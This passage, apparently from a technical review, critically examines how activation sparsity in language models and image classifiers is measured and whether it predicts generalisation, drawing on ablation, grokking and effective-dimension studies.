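Critical sparsity varies widely between tasks. LLaDA-8B is a language model that generates text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds. It could lose about 83% of its intermediate activations on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but only 51% on WinoGrande, a test of identifying what pronouns refer to. Models tend to tolerate more sparsity on tasks where they are more accurate, but the relationship is loose.

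Further training can change the result for the same architecture. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, raised the critical sparsity of Gemma3-27B's intermediate vector from 74% to 84%. In Szatkowski and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5, the value fell from 71% to 60% in the 3B model and from 72% to 69% in the 14B model, but rose from 66% to 69% in the 32B model. These results contradict their description of the difference as consistent across model families.

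Sparsifying a model can lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to what the neurons compute, such as a limit on output length. When Szatkowski and colleagues sparsified a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length before it answers, its outputs on a general knowledge test became longer, and accuracy dropped partly because some outputs reached the maximum length.

### Do larger models need a smaller share of their neurons?

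Szatkowski and colleagues conclude that critical sparsity tends to rise with model size, in line with the results for T5. The trend is clear in Gemma3 but not in Qwen2.5, whose intermediate vector has a critical sparsity of 71% at 3 billion parameters, 61% at 7 billion, 72% at 14 billion and 66% at 32 billion. The proportions of the Qwen models vary with size, which may explain some of the irregularity.

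Luo and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect on sparsity. As models grew from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the limiting share of active neurons rose by 1.7 percentage points for ReLU models and fell by 2.7 for SiLU models. A ReLU model with 2.4 billion parameters had a limit of 6.5%, close to the 6.1% of the smallest ReLU model. Shape had a clearer effect. Among ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters, narrower, deeper networks were sparser, until the share of active neurons levelled off at around 8%.

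The two results may not conflict. Luo and colleagues kept the proportions of their models similar and extrapolated to unlimited data, which removes two differences that usually come with size. Small models also approached their limits faster, so a comparison after a fixed amount of training can show a size effect that later disappears. Finally, Szatkowski and colleagues tested models with up to 32 billion parameters, far more than any model in the study by Luo and colleagues.

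The definition of critical sparsity may also contribute to the trend. Larger models are usually more accurate, and a model that scores the right answer well above the alternatives can tolerate more disruption before its output changes. Critical sparsity could therefore rise with size even if activity in larger models were no more concentrated. It is also a questionable predictor of test accuracy because it is itself computed from accuracy on tests, so a correlation between the two could partly result from the definition.

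### What a sparsity figure has to state

A sparsity figure such as 62% is hard to compare with others unless it is reported with the vector measured, the rule for counting an entry as silent, and the loss of performance that the rule allows. The SiLU model with 1.2 billion parameters has a limiting sparsity of about 62% by PPL-1%. The intermediate vector of Llama-3.2-1B, which also uses SiLU and is about the same size, reaches only 44% by critical sparsity. The models, rules, tolerances and tests all differ, and we can't tell from the two numbers which difference matters most.

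Researchers reporting a sparsity figure should also name the layers and explain how they averaged them. For a mixture-of-experts model, they must say which neurons are in the denominator. Qwen3-30B-A3B sends each token through 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. If half the neurons in those 8 experts are silent, the layer is 50% sparse counting only the experts in use, but about 97% sparse counting all of them.

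The data and the checkpoint also need to be stated, because "training sparsity" and "test sparsity" can differ in both. *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima* (2026), which links sparsity to solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, averages training sparsity over the whole of training but takes test sparsity from the last evaluation. Suppose 50% of neurons are active for the first tenth of training and 5% from then on, on both training and test data. The training figure would be 9.5% active and the test figure 5%, but the gap would come entirely from when sparsity was measured, not from a difference between familiar and new data.

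Finally, the figure should come with the share of dead neurons and the number of inputs used to find them. In a large language model, you can't prove from a sample of inputs that a neuron is dead. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) avoids this problem by using a task with only 3,125 possible inputs, each a sequence of five tokens. It runs all of them to track the share of truly dead neurons during training. Consistently active neurons matter too. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (2025) finds a subset of them in Llama-2-7B, where most neurons are rarely active. As with the diagonal and always-on tables, an average can't reveal either the dead neurons or the consistently active ones.

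## Correlations between activation sparsity and generalisation

Two groups of researchers trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 100 classes, and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One found that activations become sparser as a network starts to overfit, which is when it keeps improving on its training images but gets worse on new ones. The other found that networks with sparser neurons have a smaller generalisation gap. The two groups measured sparsity differently, and neither used the share of silent neurons.

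### How to test a predictor of generalisation

Sparsity and generalisation can easily correlate because a training setting affects both. Suppose a researcher trains half of a set of networks with weight decay and half without, and weight decay makes networks both sparser and more accurate on new data. Sparsity will then correlate with test accuracy across the whole set, even if it does not predict which of two networks with the same weight decay is more accurate.

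Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, vary many hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as batch size) and check whether a measure still ranks networks correctly by how well they generalise when only one hyperparameter changes. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, also look at the worst case, because a measure that does well on average can still rank networks backwards whenever one particular hyperparameter changes.

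If a researcher replaces some training labels with random ones, a network can fit them only by memorising, which almost guarantees a large generalisation gap. Any measure that is sensitive to wrong labels will then correlate with the gap. To be useful in practice, a measure must also correlate with the gap among networks trained on the same clean labels.

### Overfitting and the softmax measure

Huesmann, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Activation Sparsity on Overfitting in Convolutional Neural Networks*, call their measure neural activation sparsity, or NAS. It starts from the weighted sums $a_1,\dots,a_D$ that the $D$ feature maps of a layer compute at one position in the picture, before ReLU. The calculation has three steps:

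1. Turn the sums into proportions with the softmax function, $p_l = e^{a_l}/\sum_m e^{a_m}$.
2. Compute the entropy $H = -\sum_l p_l \ln p_l$ and the perplexity $e^H$, which runs from 1 if one feature map dominates to $D$ if all are equal.
3. Divide by $D$ and subtract from 1:
$$\mathrm{NAS} = 1 - \frac{e^{H}}{D}.$$

The layer's score is the median over all positions. NAS is measured before ReLU, so it is independent of the activation function but doesn't count silent neurons.

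A more serious problem is that NAS depends on scale. The list (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.11, while (10, 0, 0, 0) scores 0.75, the maximum for four feature maps. Hoyer and Gini give both lists the same score because they satisfy the Scaling criterion. The effective rank that Jin and colleagues use also gives both lists the same score, although it is based on entropy, as NAS is.

The effect is large in realistic layers too. If the weighted sums in a very wide layer follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, NAS is $1-e^{-s^2/2}$, which gives 0.12 for $s=0.5$, 0.39 for $s=1$ and 0.86 for $s=2$. ReLU would set the outputs of half the neurons to zero in all three cases.

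Huesmann and colleagues trained a small network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, three times for each setting. Its test loss began to rise after the fourth epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images). NAS rose at almost the same time, and slightly earlier in the second layer. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, delayed both rises. With batch normalisation, the test loss didn't noticeably rise and NAS levelled off. Larger networks such as VGG16 and ResNet50 showed a similar pattern. The evidence is that the curves turn at about the same time, without a correlation coefficient.

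NAS has the advantage of needing no test labels. When half of the test images were replaced with training images, the test loss no longer showed the overfitting, but NAS still rose.

Growing activations could explain much of this. Once a network classifies its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by making its outputs larger, and larger weights also produce larger weighted sums in the hidden layers. This raises NAS and can also raise test loss. For example, a two-class network that gets 70% of its test images right and always favours its chosen class by 2 units has an average cross-entropy of 0.73. If it favours the same choices by 10 units, its loss rises to 3.0 but its accuracy is still 70%. Huesmann and colleagues identify overfitting by test loss, so a change in scale could move both their NAS and test loss curves without any change in accuracy.

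The flat NAS curves under batch normalisation fit this explanation, since batch normalisation standardises the scale of each neuron. The result for L1 regularisation fits less well. L1 regularisation penalises the absolute size of the weights, which should keep activations small, yet NAS rose unusually steeply and approached 1 in every layer. There was probably some real concentration as well. Dividing each list by its standard deviation before applying the softmax would help to separate this from the effect of scale.

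### Penalising sparse activations

If sparse activations cause overfitting, preventing them should help. Huesmann and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards high perplexity in every layer except the last. An earlier version of the experiment, by Huesmann, Klemm and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting the Full Capacity of Deep Neural Networks while Avoiding Overfitting*, rewarded entropy instead and compared two optimisers, the algorithms that adjust the weights: plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The best accuracies on CIFAR-100 were:

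| Method | 2021, SGD | 2020, SGD | 2020, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 38.51% | 36.56% | 38.43% |
| Dropout | 40.34% | 42.02% | 45.07% |
| Batch normalisation | 49.47% | 50.59% | 52.92% |
| Sparsity penalty | 51.19% | 53.25% | 39.60% |

The 2021 comparison is uneven because the penalised network trained for 300 epochs and the others for 30. In the 2020 experiments, every network trained for 100 epochs, and the penalty still did better than batch normalisation with SGD, but was 13 points behind with Adam. In the smallest network, with 16 to 64 neurons per layer, the penalty reduced accuracy from 34.86% to 26.63%, though leaving the first two layers unpenalised restored it to 34.60%. An average over these settings would favour the penalty but obscure the cases where it did badly.

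Even where the penalty works, it doesn't show that dense activations generalise better. Shrinking all the weighted sums towards zero also raises perplexity, so a network can reduce the penalty by turning (10, 0, 0, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0). Limiting the size of activations might have given the same benefit.

The researchers point out a second shortcut, which is for all the feature maps to respond identically. This maximises perplexity but makes the layer useless. In 2020 they added another penalty, on correlated weights, to counter this. Adding it to the version that spared the first two layers raised accuracy from 53.87% to 54.23% in the large network with SGD.

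### Critical neurons and the generalisation gap

*Estimating the Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Sparsity* (Zhao and Zhang, 2021) measures how many neurons a network needs to recognise a class. Zhao and Zhang reason that a network that has learned what cats have in common can rely on a few cat-related neurons, whereas one that has memorised each cat picture needs many more.

They work with the last convolutional layer of VGG16, which has $M = 512$ feature maps, and with the training images of one class at a time:

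1. Rank the feature maps by their total activation on the class.
2. Silence them one after another, starting with the strongest, and record the accuracy $E(n)$ after each removal. Let $n_0$ be the number of removals that brings accuracy down to chance.
3. Start again with the complete network and silence the weakest first, which gives a second curve, $E_r(n)$. Let $n_0^r$ be the number of removals at which this curve peaks, so that $M-n_0^r$ feature maps are enough for the best performance.
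4. Combine the results into two scores:

$$\zeta = \frac{n_0 + (M-n_0^r)}{2M}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{n=0}^{M}\big|E_r(n)-E(n)\big|.$$

5. Average each score over all classes.

Suppose silencing the 50 strongest feature maps destroys a network's ability to recognise cats, and the 62 strongest are enough for its best performance. Then $\zeta = 112/1024 \approx 0.11$. If the numbers were 200 and 262, $\zeta$ would be 0.45. The other score, $\kappa$, is the area between the two accuracy curves, which is large when accuracy depends mostly on a few strong feature maps. A low $\zeta$ and a high $\kappa$ both mean that the critical neurons are sparse.

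$\zeta$ measures something different from activation sparsity. If every picture activates 50 of the 512 feature maps, about 90% of the activations are zero. If all 500 training pictures of a class activate the same 50 feature maps, silencing those 50 removes everything the layer contributes. If every picture activates its own random selection of 50, one would have to silence a large part of the layer to do as much damage. The share of zeros is the same in both networks, but $\zeta$ is much lower in the first. The two CIFAR-100 studies don't contradict each other, because NAS measures how one picture's response is spread over the feature maps, while $\zeta$ depends on whether different pictures of a class activate the same ones.

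The scores share some weaknesses of the simpler measures. Adding 512 dead feature maps to the layer would halve $\zeta$ without changing the network's output. Rescaling a neuron and its outgoing weights can also change the neuron's place in the ranking.

### How much of the correlation is label noise?

Zhao and Zhang trained 80 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-100, varying batch normalisation, dropout, momentum, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They also replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training labels with random ones. Nearly all the networks reached almost 100% training accuracy, so ranking them by generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy) is the same as ranking them by test error. The paper reports test accuracies from 0.294 to 0.987, but these must be gaps, because a network trained only on random labels would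 classify about 1% of the test images correctly.

They then fitted a linear formula, $a\zeta + b\kappa + c$, to 72 of the networks. On those networks, the fitted gaps had a correlation of 0.979 with the true ones. On the 8 networks held out, the squared errors added up to 0.023, a typical error of about 5.4 percentage points. Across 100 random splits, the sum always stayed below 0.035, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6.6 points. A rival method based on how far images lie from the decision boundary had a correlation of 0.75 and typical errors of about 25 points, partly because it worked poorly with batch normalisation.

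An error of 5 points is small compared with a range of almost 70 points, but label noise probably accounts for most of that range. Suppose the six noise levels have equal numbers of networks, their average gaps rise in even steps from 39 to 99 points, and the gaps at each level have a standard deviation of 5 points. A score that revealed only the noise level would then have a correlation of 0.97 with the gap and a typical error of 5 points. The real formula does about as well as this hypothetical score. It may contain information beyond the noise level, but the overall correlation can't show whether it does.

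Holding out networks at random doesn't help either, because the fitted and held-out sets both contain networks from every noise level. A harder test would be to fit the formula to some noise levels and predict the others, or to use only networks trained on clean labels. Zhao and Zhang report neither test for CIFAR-100.

Label noise also affects the scores directly, because the researchers run the ablations on the training set, wrong labels included. With fully random labels, the class "cat" is a collection of unrelated pictures, and recognising them unsurprisingly takes more neurons. Label noise can have the opposite effect on activation sparsity. In the image model that Li and colleagues trained on partly random labels, more neurons fell silent as the labels got worse.

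Five networks trained on ImageNet with clean labels provide a cleaner comparison:

| Network | Change from the previous one | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Standard training | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 |
| B | No data augmentation | 73.0% | 60.0% | 13.0 |
| C | No momentum | 81.8% | 54.3% | 27.5 |
| D | Less dropout | 82.8% | 44.4% | 38.4 |
| E | No dropout or weight decay | 97.8% | 37.4% | 60.4 |

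Across these five networks, $\zeta$ has a correlation of 0.998 with the gap, so the relationship can exist without label noise. However, the training aids are removed one at a time and not restored, so their individual effects are hard to separate. Training accuracy alone has a correlation of 0.98 with the gap here and requires no ablation. If $\zeta$ partly measures how closely a network fits its training images, it would correlate well with the gap in these five networks but might not among networks with equal training accuracy.

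### Harder questions, sparser hidden states

Jin and colleagues compare inputs instead of networks. They measure the sparsity of a language model's last hidden state on questions of varying difficulty. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty, the correlation between level and sparsity for Qwen2.5-7B exceeded 0.89 in absolute value on each of three measures. The model also gave fewer correct answers at the levels where its hidden states were sparser, with a correlation of −0.915 between accuracy and top-10% energy, which increases with sparsity.

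But these are correlations between averages, and with only five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging also removes most of the variation between problems, so the correlation across individual problems could still be weak even if the correlation between averages is strong.

Another dataset, DeepMath-103K, gives each problem its own difficulty score. The correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for about 2% of the variation in sparsity in the first model and 7% in the second. If we grouped problems by difficulty and averaged within each group, a correlation of 0.13 would rise to roughly 0.80 with 100 problems per group and 0.99 with 2,000. The trend may be real but still nearly useless for judging whether a particular problem is hard.

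P-values can mislead in the same way. Jin and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 problems and reported p-values below $10^{-119}$. With that many problems, a correlation of only 0.23 is enough to produce a p-value that small.

The effect also depends on the layer. In layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation between problem difficulty and top-10% energy was −0.09, so harder problems had slightly denser hidden states. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the effect as a property of the final layers.

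They found the same trend when they made questions harder by adding wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, contradicting what the model had learned, or lengthening the background text to up to 64,000 tokens. Extra answers and extra background both lengthen the prompt, so length is a possible confounder, but it can't explain everything. In one test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a false sentence ("On the inside, bananas are green") before a question about mangoes gave a top-5% energy of 0.598, compared with 0.572 for the true version, which has the same number of words. A single random word in its place gave 0.760, although that prompt was shorter.

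Jin and colleagues also used sparsity to choose worked examples for Qwen2.5-7B's prompts. The model solved 76.6% of MATH-500 when the examples' sparsity matched the question's, and 75.2% when Auto-CoT, an existing method, chose the examples. The difference is seven problems out of 500, which could easily be chance.

### Between inputs and between networks

These results compare different questions within a single network, so they do not show that a model with sparser hidden states is worse. When different networks are compared, sparser hidden states can accompany better performance.

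It does so in Jin and colleagues' own experiment with small language models, which they trained from scratch on artificial facts. Some test questions repeated facts from the training data, and the hardest required the model to combine facts by a rule. After 2,500 training steps, the smallest and largest models compared as follows:

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | Top-5% energy |
|---|---|---|---|
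| 0.02 billion parameters | Repeated facts | 64% | 26.1% |
| 0.02 billion parameters | Hardest | 31% | 26.3% |
| 1.34 billion parameters | Repeated facts | 81% | 29.6% |
| 1.34 billion parameters | Hardest | 38% | 30.1% |

Within each model, the harder questions have slightly sparser hidden states. Between the models, the more accurate one is sparser on both kinds of question, and by a much wider margin. Anyone who picked the model with the denser hidden states would pick the worse one. (The models' different widths and axes make such a comparison unreliable anyway.)

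The relationship between sparsity and accuracy also changes during training. In the largest model, top-5% energy rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 over the first 1,300 steps, while accuracy climbed from around 10% to over 60%. Energy then fell to 0.278 by step 5,000, while accuracy stayed near 75%. The model was therefore almost equally sparse when untrained and when fully trained. Jin and colleagues interpret the rise as the model selecting useful features and the fall as it spreading what it has learned over more dimensions.

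For comparison, the top 5% of a long list of random values from a normal distribution hold 27.9% of the energy. The model's hidden states started out about as concentrated as random numbers, became moderately more concentrated, and then returned to their starting level. The final states can still contain information that doesn't show up as unevenness along these axes.

Jin and colleagues also prove that such a trajectory can happen, but the proof doesn't match the experiment very well. In the proof, weight decay makes activations shrink early in training, and examples that the model still gets wrong make them grow again later, but the small models in the experiment had no weight decay. The proof also tracks the mean absolute activation, which can fall without activations becoming more concentrated. And it treats the two phases separately, without showing that the first leads to the second.

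### Effective dimension in 52 image classifiers

For a comparison across many finished networks, there is Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*. It covers 52 ImageNet classifiers from 13 families, with test accuracies from 58.1% to 85.8%. The measure is effective dimension, which describes in how many directions a layer's activations vary from image to image. With $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ as the variances along the principal components (the independent directions of variation), it is

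$$\mathrm{EffDim} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Effective dimension ranges from 1, when all the variance lies in one direction, to $d$, when the variance is equal in all directions. Dividing it by $d$ gives the Treves-Rolls formula, applied to variances instead of activations.

Effective dimension is not a measure of activation sparsity because, like the effective rank that Szatkowski and colleagues computed, it doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The diagonal table from earlier, with one active neuron per input, has an effective dimension of 3. Rotating it so that every entry is 0.5 or −0.5 reduces the share of zeros from 75% to 0% but leaves the effective dimension at 3.

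Yadav reports a correlation of 0.75 between accuracy and the effective dimension of the final representation, after adjusting for the number of parameters. That figure comes from running the networks on CIFAR-10 images, which they were not trained on. On ImageNet images the results were:

| Quantity | Correlation with accuracy | After adjusting for size |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension, final representation | 0.50 | 0.67 |
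| Compression | −0.65 | −0.71 |
| Number of layers | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Compression is the logarithm of the ratio of the final layer's effective dimension to the first layer's. The number of layers, which is known from the design, correlates with generalisation more strongly than effective dimension does before adjusting for network size, and only slightly less strongly afterwards. Architecture and training method may also affect the results, since the classifiers range from VGG to much newer designs and adjusting for size doesn't remove these effects. Networks from the same family resemble each other, so the 52 networks provide less evidence than 52 independent cases would.

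In language models the correlation had the opposite sign. Among eight models trained to tell positive from negative film reviews, accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with final effective dimension. A predictor can't help anyone choose a network if they need to know the accuracies to tell whether a high value is good or bad. The paper proposes using the absolute value of compression instead, but supports this for text-generating models with a correlation of 0.69 between compression and final effective dimension. That correlation doesn't involve accuracy, and compression is partly defined by final effective dimension.

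The direction isn't stable among image networks either. Yadav trained 11 networks on CIFAR-10, and the more accurate ones tended to have a higher effective dimension. Three of the architectures also appear in a later experiment, in less accurate versions:

| Architecture | Accuracy | Effective dimension | Accuracy, later version | Effective dimension, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.4% | 4.1 | 86.8% | 9.8 |
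| ResNet34 | 94.6% | 3.8 | 85.9% | 9.2 |
| DenseNet121 | 95.3% | 4.2 | 88.4% | 10.0 |

In all three, the less accurate version has more than twice the effective dimension. The correlation reverses when the architecture is held fixed, as Jiang and colleagues recommend.

The later experiment was meant to show causation by adding noise to the activations. Noise raised effective dimension and lowered accuracy, but it also destroys information directly, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of effective dimension. Nor was the drop in accuracy proportional to the rise in effective dimension. ResNet18 lost 1.5 points of accuracy when its effective dimension rose by 219, while DenseNet121 lost 75.7 points when its effective dimension rose by 666. In a second test, removing the minor directions of variation lowered ResNet18's effective dimension by 1.0 and left its accuracy almost unchanged.

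### Sparsity during grokking

Grokking seems like an ideal case for these measures because training accuracy doesn't indicate when test accuracy will rise. In *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, Golechha (2024) proposed tracking three quantities instead: activation sparsity, an entropy of the absolute weights, and the change in a network's outputs from setting 10% of its weights to zero. Golechha found that these correlated with grokking more strongly than the overall size of the weights did.

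Hyperparameters can produce such a correlation by affecting both sparsity and generalisation. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025), the share of inactive neurons fell quickly while the network memorised and then rose again. Stronger weight decay made this turning point come earlier and shortened the delay before generalisation. In *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025), a network with standard initial weights and no weight decay showed no change in sparsity and did not grok. Both results are compatible with sparsity helping the network to generalise, but equally with weight decay causing the two separately. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes the kind of control that would help distinguish these explanations. It separates the growth of the weights from a drop in an entropy measure, and identifies the entropy as the more immediate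 cause of the delay.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) summarises work by Merrill and colleagues in which the weights that contribute to the output also became sparser just as grokking began. The paper objects that this and the other proposed measures lack a theory of why generalisation is delayed.

Test accuracy rises during grokking, so within a single run it will correlate with any quantity that rises steadily with training time. Testing whether sparsity tracks more than training time requires a run in which test accuracy rises and then falls.

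Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons on 1,000 handwritten digits. They used no weight decay and trained for 10 million steps, far longer than usual. Test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. It then fell to around 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect.

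Activation sparsity, measured as the share of activations below a fixed threshold, rose as the network memorised and as it began to generalise, dipped slightly around the best test accuracy, and then kept rising through the collapse. It rose because the neurons became less active. Growing activations might explain a rise in NAS, but they can't explain this one, because larger activations would put fewer neurons below a fixed threshold.

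Prakash and Martin found that sparsity had a similar value at the peak of test accuracy and in the collapsed network. The dip wasn't a reliable warning either, since a similar bend appeared in a run with weight decay, where test accuracy fell only slightly. They prefer a different signal, unusually large eigenvalues in randomly shuffled copies of the weight matrices, which appeared only when the collapse began. Martin develops the software that detects these eigenvalues, so an independent comparison would be welcome. The case against sparsity doesn't depend on that comparison, though, because in the run that collapsed, sparsity rose both while test accuracy improved and while it later fell.

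## Experiments that remove selective neurons

Researchers can test whether a network depends on its selective neurons by removing them, which is called ablation. This is more direct than comparing networks, because correlations between networks can't show that dependence. Morcos and colleagues removed neurons from image classifiers and found that networks able to tolerate the loss of many neurons tend to do better on new images. They also found that a neuron's class selectivity barely predicts how much removing it affects performance.

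### One neuron or many

In single ablation, a researcher removes one neuron, measures the drop in performance, and restores the neuron before removing the next. In cumulative ablation, the researcher removes neurons without restoring them and plots accuracy against the fraction removed.

A neuron's selectivity and the effect of removing it can disagree completely. If two neurons are both 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the network answers "cat" when their sum is above 0.5, removing either neuron changes no answers, but removing both makes every answer "dog". Removing one neuron at a time would therefore make both seem useless, although each detects cats perfectly. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, describe the opposite case. Two on/off neurons are each active for half of the cats and half of the dogs, but exactly one is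 active when the picture shows a cat, and both or neither when it shows a dog. Neither neuron is selective, yet removing either one reduces accuracy to 50%.

The order of removal determines what a cumulative curve measures. Removing neurons at random and averaging over several orders measures how fragile the whole network is. Removing the most selective neurons first and comparing the curve with the random one tests whether selectivity identifies the important neurons.

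The value that replaces a neuron's activation also matters. Setting a neuron to its mean activation is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the next layer's biases to make up for its average contribution. Morcos and colleagues found this more damaging than setting the neuron to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks, perhaps because a ReLU neuron is often at zero and may rarely be near its mean. Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce this in general, and in their networks the better choice depended on the activation function, the training method and the order of removal. For groups of neurons in language models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found correlations of 0.80 to 0.98 between the accuracy losses from the two methods, so the choice seems to matter less there.

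### Networks that memorise are more fragile

Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network needs more of its capacity to memorise examples than to learn a general rule, so a neuron removed at random is more likely to be one that a memorising network uses. They tested this on a fully connected network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. For each, they randomised different fractions of the training labels and removed neurons in ten random orders. They measured training accuracy because a network can't generalise from random labels.

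Networks trained on random labels lost accuracy faster in all three cases, although a larger share of random labels didn't always lead to a faster loss. Adding random noise to every neuron also did more damage to these memorising networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Such noise disturbs mixtures of neurons, so the fragility isn't limited to individual neurons.

To check that the effect didn't depend on random labels, Morcos and colleagues also trained 200 networks with the same architecture on clean CIFAR-10 labels, varying only the initial weights, the order of the training data and the learning rate. The five that generalised best were more robust than the five that generalised worst.

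Many networks can be compared by the area under their cumulative ablation curves. If a network with ten classes stays at 100% accuracy until 80% of its neurons are removed and then drops to chance (10%), the area is 0.82. If its accuracy falls in a straight line from 100% to chance, the area is 0.55. Across 192 CIFAR-10 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy.

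They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area:

| The chosen setting was | Chosen by area | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| the best of the 48 | 13% | 2% |
| among the best 5 | 83% | 10% |
| among the best 10 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen setting was only 1 percentage point less accurate than the best one, a strong result for a measure that needs no test data. But the experiment combines changes in learning rate and batch size, whereas Jiang and colleagues' stricter test changes one setting at a time. Morcos and colleagues call their experiment a proof of principle and say the measure still needs testing on more complicated datasets.

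Training methods can also change the curve. A network can become robust to dropout by storing copies of the same information in several neurons. Even networks trained on random labels with dropout kept most of their accuracy until the share of removed neurons reached the dropout rate. Soon after that, they lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on true labels. A test that removed only 10% of the neurons might not have shown this difference.

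### Selectivity barely predicts importance

Selectivity is a property of one neuron, so a whole network's reliance on single neurons doesn't show whether the selective ones matter. A network can rely heavily on a few neurons that aren't selective, or contain many selective neurons that it could do without. Morcos and colleagues therefore tested selectivity separately, by removing neurons one at a time and comparing each neuron's class selectivity index (SI) with the effect of its removal on test loss.

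On MNIST, the rank correlation between SI and importance was 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. On ImageNet, selective neurons were no more important than the others, and using mutual information instead of SI gave similar results. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) also found that removing selective neurons from a fully trained ResNet-50 did less damage than removing random ones.

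Batch normalisation, which lowered the selectivity index and raised mutual information, also made the CIFAR-10 networks more robust to ablation. Morcos and colleagues suggest that highly selective neurons may even be harmful. Their evidence is weak, because batch normalisation also changes training in many other ways, and a neuron that a network can do without isn't necessarily harmful.

Selective neurons can also look unimportant for a simpler reason: they are active on few inputs. Setting a ReLU neuron to zero changes nothing on inputs where its output is already zero. If a neuron is active on only one of 1,000 equally common classes, removing it can change at most 0.1% of the network's answers, even if the network can't recognise that class without it. Removing a neuron that is active on every class could change all the answers.

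### Damage to particular classes

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) measured how removing a single neuron changed accuracy on each class. They trained AlexNet to recognise 365 kinds of scene and found a neuron in its last convolutional layer that responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. More than half of the neurons in that layer caused a loss of over 10 points in at least one class when removed individually.

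The largest of 365 losses will usually be above zero by chance, because almost any change to a network alters some answers. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this by removing random mixtures of a layer's neurons. Removing these mixtures caused smaller maximum losses than removing single neurons, so the neurons' effects on particular classes are not just chance.

Selectivity is still a loose guide to these effects. Zhou and colleagues call it a reasonably good predictor of the maximum class loss, but *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about 0.22 in magnitude and notes that many highly selective neurons were unimportant. Zhou and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict which class a neuron's removal would damage most, based on the neuron's selectivity for every class. In networks it hadn't been trained on, the classifier was right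 for only 38% of neurons, though this is far better than chance.

Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, found a similar trade-off between classes. They removed each of the 4,096 neurons in two layers of AlexNet and VGG-19, one at a time, and measured the loss on 5,000 ImageNet images. The correlations between a neuron's score and the rise in loss were all negative:

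| Layer | Class selectivity | Lifetime sparseness |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet fc6 | −0.43 | −0.51 |
| AlexNet fc7 | −0.09 | −0.08 |
| VGG-19 fc6 | −0.32 | −0.41 |
| VGG-19 fc7 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

Despite the paper's title, removing a typical neuron made performance slightly worse. However, AlexNet's fc6 layer had 597 neurons with above-median selectivity whose removal lowered the loss. Removing one of these typically raised the loss for its preferred class and lowered it for the other classes, so the neuron helped with one class and slightly hurt the others.

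When Kanda and colleagues removed many neurons at once, the networks that kept a mixture of selective and non-selective neurons were the most accurate. Based on single ablation, one might have kept only the non-selective neurons. However, the experiment used only the five images per class that the networks handled best (5,000 in total), and selective neurons may play a different role for harder images.

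### Comparing neurons within a layer

Amjad and colleagues argue that comparing neurons from different layers can hide the value of selectivity. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, then ranked the neurons by mutual information and by KL selectivity, their measure based on each neuron's most distinctive class.

When all the neurons in an MNIST network were ranked together by mutual information, removing the lowest-scoring ones first did more damage than removing neurons at random. Most of the low-scoring neurons were in the first layer, which extracts general features that the second layer depends on. But within each layer of ReLU networks, removing high-scoring neurons first generally did more damage than random removal, and removing low-scoring ones first did less. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within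 groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

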